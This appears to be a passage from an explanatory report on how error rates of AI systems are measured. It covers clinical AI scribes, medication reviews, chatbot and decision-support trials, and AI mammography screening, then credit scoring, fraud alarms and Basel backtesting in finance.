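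Overall quality scores are not much easier to interpret. Palm and colleagues found that one of their two cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than the others. This had little effect on the comparison between AI and human notes, because the same two people scored both, but it made cardiology look worse than other specialties. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, pairs of scores on a similar scale for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, so one reviewer's score was almost useless for predicting another's.

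Averaging scores from many reviewers makes the result depend less on any one reviewer's judgment. UW Medicine describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes on the same five visits, and 30 people scored the notes without knowing who wrote them. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. This is better evidence than one reviewer's scores that the human notes were superior on those visits, but quality scores can't be converted into an error rate.

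### Why the rates for notes can't be ranked

The table also includes a pilot project in which physicians reviewed 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them (Medical Economics, 2026).

| Study | Published rate | What counted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% of notes | Any error that survived a strict review | AI models |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences | Invented content | Two doctors and a senior clinician |
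| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Relevant content missing from the note | The same reviewers |
| Palm and colleagues | 31% for AI notes, 20% for physicians' notes | Invented content | Two clinicians who didn't know the source |
| Medical Economics | 18% of notes | Accidental omissions | The physicians who used the scribe |

Most of the roughly 20-fold gap between 1.47% and 31.3% could come from the different units used for the two rates. The 191 inventions could have affected as many as 42% of the 450 notes, or far fewer if many were in the same notes. Without the number of affected notes, nobody can tell which study found the higher rate.

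Fox and colleagues and Palm and colleagues both found errors in about 31% of AI notes, but the match can mislead because only Fox's figure includes omissions and wrong doses. Palm's reviewers were also clinicians who were not told to defend the note.

The rates match most closely for omissions. The audit found at least one in 15.4% of notes, and the pilot's rate was 18%. The two rates use the same unit, but the physicians were judging notes from their own clinics, where they could rely on memory and may have been too busy to check carefully. The agreement is mildly reassuring but could easily be a coincidence.

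### Medication reviews in the NHS

An AI's check of a patient's medicines is harder to judge than a note it writes, because the reviewer has to decide what the right treatment would be. Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients from the records of 2,125,549 adults in northwest England, and kept 277 after removing cases with poor data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, read each patient's coded history, listed any problems with the medicines and proposed what to do. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then marked its answers.

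The clinician found a problem in 206 patients, and the system had flagged all of them, for a sensitivity of 100%. It did not flag 59 of the other 71, for a specificity of 83.1%. But a patient counted as correctly flagged even if the system found only one of several problems or added false ones.

The results were much worse when the whole response had to be right. Of the 206 patients with a problem, the system listed exactly the right problems for 121, and for 71 of those it also proposed the right action. Adding the 59 patients it correctly left alone gives 130 of 277, or 46.9%. Those 59 raise the overall rate. Among patients who needed a change, the whole response was right for only 34%.

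The researchers chose many of the patients because they seemed likely to have problems, so three-quarters of the sample had one. That helps explain why 94.5% of the system's alarms were correct. As with fraud alerts, this share falls when problems are rarer. If only one patient in ten had a problem and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 40% of alarms would be correct.

The clinician could also see the system's answers while judging each patient, which probably increased agreement. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the system ten more times on each patient. Its answers varied between runs, especially for patients in whom it had first found no problem. In those patients, it again found no problem only 62.9% of the time. Given this inconsistency, the researchers expected the system and an independent clinician to agree on whether there was a problem in at most 87.8%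 of patients. The actual agreement was 95.7%. The gap of about 8 percentage points suggests that the system's answers influenced the clinician, so the 100% sensitivity is probably too high. Because the study used only one clinician, it also can't show how often a second would have disagreed.

### Failures of context and failures of knowledge

Normand and colleagues broke the system's mistakes down into 178 failures. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual, such as claiming that a heart drug contained an opioid. They attributed the other 153 (86%) to context, meaning that the system had the relevant medical knowledge but misapplied it to the patient.

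In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and documented frailty had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier. The system recommended restarting all four, which the clinician considered inappropriate for her, though it might suit a younger patient. In another case, a woman was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg together. The system treated the smaller tablet as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping it, but she needed both because no single tablet supplies her 3.75 mg dose.

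Context caused so many failures for several reasons. Facts about drugs are widely published, but the reasons for a patient's treatment are often recorded only in a doctor's written notes. The system was given none of these notes because the researchers had only coded data. It also had to answer in one attempt and couldn't request more information.

The instructions probably contributed too, because they told the system to recommend specific actions and not simply refer the patient to a specialist. For one patient taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, the system recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have caused a serious illness to return. The clinician thought it should have sought specialist advice. The researchers acknowledge that asking for decisive answers may have made the system overconfident. Overconfidence was the largest category, with 51 failures.

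The split between context and knowledge also depends partly on labeling. The researchers counted 30 misunderstandings of British medical practice as failures of context, but they also describe them as gaps in the model's knowledge. Counting all 30 as knowledge failures would raise that share from 14% to 31%, and context would still account for most failures. The ramipril case supports the researchers' labeling, because the system didn't use information in its instructions that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose.

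A clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm. Since gpt-oss-120b is much weaker than today's leading models, the 46.9% is poor evidence of how a current system would do. The gap between spotting a problem and knowing what to do about it is still worth measuring in newer models.

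### What a published rate should come with

NHS England tells organizations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues note that its guidance sets no standard for measuring that rate. Suppliers can therefore choose a method that favors their product. One vendor reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted information as missing only if the omission was major or critical.

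To interpret a supplier's error rate, a hospital needs the exact instructions the reviewers followed, including how serious a flaw had to be to count as an error. It also needs to know who the reviewers were, whether they worked for the supplier, and whether they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. At least two people should judge some of the same cases, and the supplier should report how far their agreement exceeded chance. The supplier should also state the unit of the error rate. If the rate is per sentence, the supplier should add the share of notes affected, because doctors sign whole notes.

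A hospital can compare products by applying the same review to all of them. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to review their 565 notes. A much smaller review may not be enough, because their sample of 115 notes gave a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points. The hospital should also include notes that its own doctors wrote for the same consultations. Otherwise, it would not know whether switching to even the best scribe would add or remove errors.

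## Experiments with patients and doctors using AI

Experts can check an AI system's advice for errors such as a wrong dose, but whether a patient takes that dose also depends on the person who reads the advice. To measure the errors people and AI make together, researchers give AI to some people and not to others, then compare their decisions or their patients' outcomes.

### How people change an AI system's error rate

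The combined error rate is the sum of two parts:

combined error rate = (AI's error rate × share of its errors that the user accepts) + (share of AI answers that are correct × share of those that the user rejects or misunderstands)

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases. A specialist who corrects 80% of its errors and overrules 2% of its correct answers leaves 2% of cases wrong and adds errors in another 1.8%, for a combined error rate of 3.8%. A patient who accepts every error and misunderstands a third of the correct answers ends up wrong in 10% + 30%, or 40%, of cases. That is four times the system's own error rate, but the system has still helped if the patient would have been wrong half the time without it.

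Users can also raise the system's own error rate, for example by leaving out a symptom. And AI can lead people to make worse decisions than they would have made alone. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes research in which clinicians did so by following bad AI advice that they could have recognized as wrong.

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI by choosing at random who is given it. Both groups should then have about the same mix of skill and hard cases, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the AI. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would not isolate its effect, because doctors may turn to a chatbot mainly for their hardest cases, which would make AI look harmful even if it helped. Researchers also have to analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who ignored the AI, because otherwise the comparison again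 depends on who chose to use it.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in a medical scenario. In one of the ten scenarios, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each one, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

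The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the user | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
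|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, with no detectable difference. However, its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%.

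Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that users gave only part of the necessary information at the start of 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

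Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than choosing at random.

Scoring explains part of the gap between models and users. A longer list is more likely to include at least one relevant condition, and users gave short lists. The question about the course of action allowed only one answer, and the models' average of 56.3% on it was much closer to the users' results.

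The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. A newer model would probably do better alone, but that might not help its users much. Users passed on only about half of the relevant conditions that the chatbot mentioned, even assuming that every correct answer came from it. If that share stayed the same and a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, about half of its users would still not name one in their answers. However, a newer model could also raise the share by asking more questions and giving one clear recommendation.

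Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these three models were no better than people's usual sources for deciding what to do. The participants were healthy volunteers who had to learn their symptoms from a page. Real patients know their symptoms better, but may be too frightened or ill to describe them well.

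The researchers also replaced the volunteers with LLMs that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results in each scenario barely predicted those of real people. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the scenarios in which real people do poorly.

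### Physicians with an AI assistant

AI helped physicians in the randomized part of the NOHARM study. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalists each write plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, the physicians could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches. For another two they had a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use any tool, including AI. In this crossover design, every physician worked under every condition, so a few very strong physicians couldn't make one condition look better than another. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and graded all 606 plans the same way as the AI systems' answers.

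The physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many of the AI systems working alone. Bean and colleagues cite a result for chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

Some physicians who had access to the AI never used it. The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI, but this comparison was not randomized. Physicians who chose to use it may have been more skilled, or may have used it on cases where it was more likely to help.

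Those who did use GPT-5.4 sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had included all its recommendations, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians and the AI had evidently made different mistakes, so each could have filled gaps in the other's plan.

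Following every suggestion might work less well in a clinic. The marking scheme doesn't account for cost, and patients might not want all the extra tests and appointments. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which physicians may do without writing them in a plan. The experiment measured how closely written plans matched specialists' ratings, so it doesn't show how many patients the AI would have protected from harm.

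Different AI systems can also correct one another. Teams of models from several companies scored higher than teams in which models from one company reviewed their own work. But adding models didn't always help, and the gains depended on using a strong model as the final reviewer.

### AI advice during visits in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends what the clinician enters in the patient's record to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

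Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult, so a patient's group depended on which clinician they saw. The analysis covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results for March 1 to April 18, 2025, after the first month of training. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

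| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The difference in error rates between the groups is better evidence than the rates. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), so a different panel might have found treatment errors in far fewer than half of the visits. But the raters didn't know who had used AI, so their disagreements are more likely to have hidden a difference between the groups than to have created one.

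Fuller notes may explain part of the improvement. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers could receive a better rating for identical care. This probably matters most for history-taking, which showed the largest reduction in errors. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

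OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the main result.

### What changed after active rollout

Installing the tool was not enough to make clinicians follow its advice. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda could compare the two groups because AI Consult also ran invisibly for clinicians without access. In one visit early in the rollout, the tool correctly produced several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen, but the infant later died. The alerts did not always display properly at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

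Penda fixed the software's delays and in March began a more active rollout. Colleagues coached one another on the tool, and managers showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with access but stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with access also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the tool.

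The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterward. Coaching probably contributed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the tool helped. Penda did not randomly assign the coaching, the software improved over the same period, and the confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller after the first month.

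### Patient outcomes in the later trial

The reduction in rated errors did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. In follow-up calls for the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients responded.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics that measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Staff called the patients, and physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in judged the reported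 events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

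The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest benefit. If failures fell by 13%, as the rated treatment errors did in the first study, a trial of the same design would need more than 60,000 patients in each group to detect the drop reliably.

Physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's records and again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. Most rated errors don't seem to cause a treatment failure within two weeks. Physicians had found treatment errors in about 57% of the earlier visits without AI, while treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control patients. Even if every failure came from a rated error, only about one such error in 28 would have led to a failure. Many patients recover from minor illnesses whatever the treatment, and some errors may do harm only later.

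Clinicians also continued to ignore some good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. It began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

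### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can't easily count the cancers that screening misses, because women with a clear scan usually have no further tests. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. By one estimate in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), 20% to 30% of these cancers could have been spotted on the earlier scan. The rest should be about equally common in both groups of a randomized trial, so a large difference in interval cancers would still show that one method misses fewer cancers.

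In this trial, the AI sorted scans by risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial compares two ways of running a screening program and can't show the AI's own error rate.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
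| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the reduction in missed cancers. Sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them.

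Finding these cancers early could save lives if they would have become dangerous, but could otherwise lead to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Without them, it would have detected 273 of 355 cancers, a sensitivity of 77%, about halfway between the two published figures.

The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumors (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small. The trial used one AI system and one type of scanner. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and ecancer cautions that the results may not apply to less experienced ones.

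### Which experiments measured harm

Only the second Kenyan trial and the Swedish trial used what later happened to patients as their main measure.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Who or what decided | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Wrong choices in imaginary scenarios | Doctors' answer key | Judges' rating |
| Wu and colleagues | Faults in written plans | Physicians' ratings, which an LLM applied | Judges' rating |
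| Korom and colleagues | Faults in the records of real visits | Physicians who didn't know the group | Judges' rating |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failures within 14 days | Patients' reports and a physician panel | Mostly harm |
| Gommers and colleagues | Interval cancers | Later diagnoses | Delayed diagnosis, which can cause harm |

Even treatment failure and interval cancers are imperfect measures, because physicians had to judge some of the events counted as treatment failures, and not every interval cancer results from a mistake. Deaths would be a clearer measure of harm, but they are too rare in primary care and happen too long after screening for trials of this size and length to use them.

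### The same question in finance

The financial tests described earlier measured advice without observing people act on it. Choukhmane and colleagues came closest, because their simulation used questions real people had written. The simulation can therefore capture the effect of a badly worded question, but not what happens when someone misunderstands or ignores the answer.

A similar experiment would randomly assign savers to use a chatbot or their usual sources, then track their pension contributions, missed deadlines and avoidable charges. Account records could supply many of these outcomes without a panel of judges, although some would take years to appear. A lender could randomly give AI forecasts to half of its loan officers and compare the two groups' repayment rates, though this would still miss applicants who were wrongly refused.

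## Credit, fraud and risk models checked against what happened

Banks can check a model that predicts defaults, fraud or trading losses by comparing its past predictions with what happened, a method they call backtesting. Checking a chatbot's financial advice, by contrast, usually takes an expert.

To backtest a lending model, an analyst waits for loans to end, then compares the default risks the model predicted when people applied with the defaults that occurred. The model must not have been trained on those loans, because it could then reproduce their outcomes without being able to predict new ones. A bank that checks three-year loans after six months will count many future defaults as successes. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies how to estimate risk from incomplete records, uses loans that the US online lender LendingClub issued in 2012, and includes only those that borrowers had either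 repaid or defaulted on. But by the time the results are in, the lender may have replaced the model.

### The two errors in lending

A lender can lend to someone who defaults, or refuse someone who would have repaid. Lending to a defaulter usually costs the lender more, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Suppose a $10,000 loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. One default then wipes out the profit on six good loans. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when

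(1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $6,000

which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. On average, the lender makes money on applicants below that risk and loses money on those above it.

These are only the lender's costs. An applicant who needs the loan to repair the car she drives to work may lose far more from a refusal than the $1,000 the lender gives up.

### Ranking and calibration

A lending model has to put applicants in the right order of risk, and it has to give each of them the right probability of default. Lenders measure the ordering with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many lenders use the Gini coefficient instead, which puts guessing at 0:

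Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The table shows two models' predictions for the same five borrowers.

| What the borrower did | Model A's predicted risk | Model B's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 40% | 20% |
| Repaid | 30% | 15% |
| Defaulted | 20% | 10% |
| Repaid | 10% | 5% |
| Repaid | 4% | 2% |

There are six ways to pair a defaulter with someone who repaid. Model A ranks five of the pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, and its Gini is 0.67. Model B has the same AUC and Gini, because halving every prediction leaves the order unchanged.

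The models can't both be right about the probabilities, and the difference affects who gets a loan. With a cutoff of 14%, Model A would refuse the third borrower and Model B would approve him. If the true risk is 20%, the lender loses an average of $400 on each loan like his.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual default rates. To check it, an analyst groups borrowers by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with its default rate. If 1,000 borrowers had a predicted risk of 10% and 200 of them defaulted, the model predicted only half the actual risk, however well it ranked them. This can happen when a recession raises everyone's risk but leaves their order about the same. A model that gives every applicant the average default rate is right on average, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't help a lender choose between applicants.

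The Brier score reflects both how well a model ranks borrowers by risk and how accurate its probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, where a default is 1 and repayment is 0. A prediction of 10% gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults, so lower scores are better. A poor score doesn't show whether the problem is the ranking or the probabilities.

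AUC also covers the ranking of all applicants, while a lender that approves 30% of them mostly needs the ranking to be correct near its cutoff. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore also measured the default rate among the applicants a model rated safest.

### Applicants who never got a loan

An ordinary backtest covers only approved applicants. The LendingClub data contain 390,644 applications from 2012, which led to 53,367 loans and 8,644 defaults, a default rate of 16%. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. The default rate across all applicants would have been 2% if all of them had repaid and 89% if none had. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records alone can't narrow the range. Extrapolating from approved borrowers is also risky, because LendingClub lent to none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660.

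Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to their data, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) argues that the data may not contain the information needed to do this. Its example is a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The default rate across all applicants would be about 8% if 10% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and about 19% if 30% would have. The bank's repayment records would be identical in both cases.

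The paper also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall (the share of defaulters it identifies) falls sharply. This can happen because most borrowers repay, so a model can become more accurate by predicting repayment more often.

Checking a model against a lender's past refusals doesn't show how often the model is wrong. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model that scores small Malaysian businesses using their bank statements. Its developers built it on approved applicants and then applied it to 264 refused ones. It rated 256 of them (97%) as high risk, which the paper treats as evidence that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But there were no repayment outcomes for the 264, so the result shows only that the model's ratings mostly matched the lender's decisions, and both could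 be wrong about the same applicants.

The most direct solution is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a lender that normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. They estimated a model's AUC from borrowers accepted in the usual way and compared it with the AUC in the random sample. The estimate was typically off by 0.12, a large error on a scale where useful models fall between 0.5 and 1. Estimates of the default rate among the safest applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

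The problem was much worse in their simulation with artificial applicants. When the researchers checked a model only on accepted borrowers, the applicants it rated safest appeared to have a default rate of 1.4%, but the true rate among new applicants was 21%.

Kozodoi and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to evaluate a model. They roughly estimated each refused applicant's probability of default, used it to simulate whether the applicant defaulted, calculated the model's accuracy across all applicants, and repeated this many times. The typical error in the AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. The method depends on the estimated probabilities, but in the simulation even poor estimates gave better results than ignoring refused applicants.

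Reject inference helped less. The researchers' best version raised the model's AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and cut the default rate among the safest applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. The seemingly cautious assumption that every refused applicant would have defaulted lowered the AUC to 0.668.

Random approval is rare because it is expensive. With the profits and losses in the earlier example, a lender that made 500 random loans to people with a 40% risk of default would lose about $900,000. The unbiased estimate of its error rate could be worth that loss if the lender makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year.

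Recent papers on this problem often rely on old lending records. *Hidden Tails* uses loans from 2012, and researchers first published an analysis of the German data in 2013. These records are useful for testing statistical methods, but they can't show how often the machine learning models lenders use today are wrong.

### Lower accuracy for people with thin credit files

A model can have a good overall AUC and still rank risk poorly within some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to examine how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants, including those whom lenders refused.

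To fill in the missing outcomes, they looked at applicants' other debts. An applicant counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of the mortgage application. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their credit report. The measure is imperfect because someone short of money might skip a card payment to keep up with the mortgage, but it predicted mortgage default among approved applicants.

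The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Much of the difference came from thin credit files, which record few past loans. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. The equivalent Gini coefficients are 0.44 and 0.70, so the score's advantage over guessing was more than a third smaller for people with one or two accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have so few accounts.

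Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would close the gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, including two machine learning models that used 219 facts from each credit report. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the groups equal weight in training, but neither change had much effect. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer accounts and more past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default, whose first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable.

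This is good evidence that changing the algorithm isn't enough when the credit file contains too little information. New data, such as rent payments, might still help. The researchers added records of payday loans, which traditional credit reports often leave out, but this didn't reduce the gap. They also had to infer minority status from names and addresses and use estimated incomes, so they probably put some people in the wrong group.

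A noisy score can also look biased. Suppose two groups have the same mix of safe and risky borrowers, but the score contains more random error for one of them. Low scores in that group are more often due to random error, so its low scorers default less often than the other group's, and its high scorers default more often. The same score then corresponds to different risks in the two groups, even though the model doesn't systematically favor either.

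Using an economic model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people it was already efficient to lend to. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how lenders decide, so they are less certain than the measured difference in AUC.

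### Fraud alarms

Most fraud alarms are false because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 1 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the frauds and flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| No alarm | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are right. The filter still has an AUC of 0.945, because AUC is based on comparing one fraud with one honest payment and doesn't depend on how many honest payments there are. The filter could flag only 0.09% of honest payments if half of its alarms were to be right while it still caught 900 frauds.

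Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be real fraud depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If an employee spends ten minutes on each one, the bank spends about two hours per fraud caught, which is worthwhile if the average fraud costs thousands of dollars. A text message asking the customer to confirm the payment costs even less. If the bank freezes the account, it locks out about 11 honest customers for every fraud it stops.

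The bank also needs to know which payments were really fraudulent. It usually finds out when customers dispute a payment or an investigator contacts them about an alarm. Frauds that the filter missed enter the records only if someone notices and reports them. If the filter catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and customers report only 50 of the 100 it missed, the bank will count 950 frauds and calculate that it caught about 95% of them, when the true figure is 90%. Scams in which customers send the money themselves are especially easy to undercount, because victims may not realize for weeks or may be too embarrassed to report them.

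Some customers also dispute payments they really made. If the bank believes them, it wrongly counts those payments as frauds that the filter missed. Anyone publishing a catch rate should therefore say who confirmed the frauds and how long the bank waited for reports.

### The Basel test of trading losses

Trading models are easier to check than credit or fraud models because the bank learns its profit or loss every day, whereas it can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and some frauds go unreported. The Basel test described earlier counts exceptions, which are days when the loss is larger than the model's 99% forecast. Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow (or amber) zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

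The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each result for accurate and inaccurate models, assuming that the days are independent:

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
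| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone and only a 3% chance of landing in the red zone, so the test reliably catches only very bad models. Lowering the limit on exceptions would catch more inaccurate models but would also fail more models that are accurate. No single limit keeps both mistakes rare, so the Committee uses three zones and lets banks present other evidence when a result is yellow.

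More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, the Committee's method would allow up to 14 exceptions in the green zone, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate would land there only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and a bank may change its model or investments long before then.

To set the capital a bank must hold, supervisors multiply its measured risk by at least 1.5. As a penalty for exceptions, the multiplier rises to 1.7 at five and 2 at ten. A forecast that holds on only 98% of days would produce five exceptions in 250 days on average. If losses follow a normal distribution, raising that forecast by about 13% would make it hold on 99% of days, which matches the increase from 1.5 to 1.7. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the proper correction could be larger.

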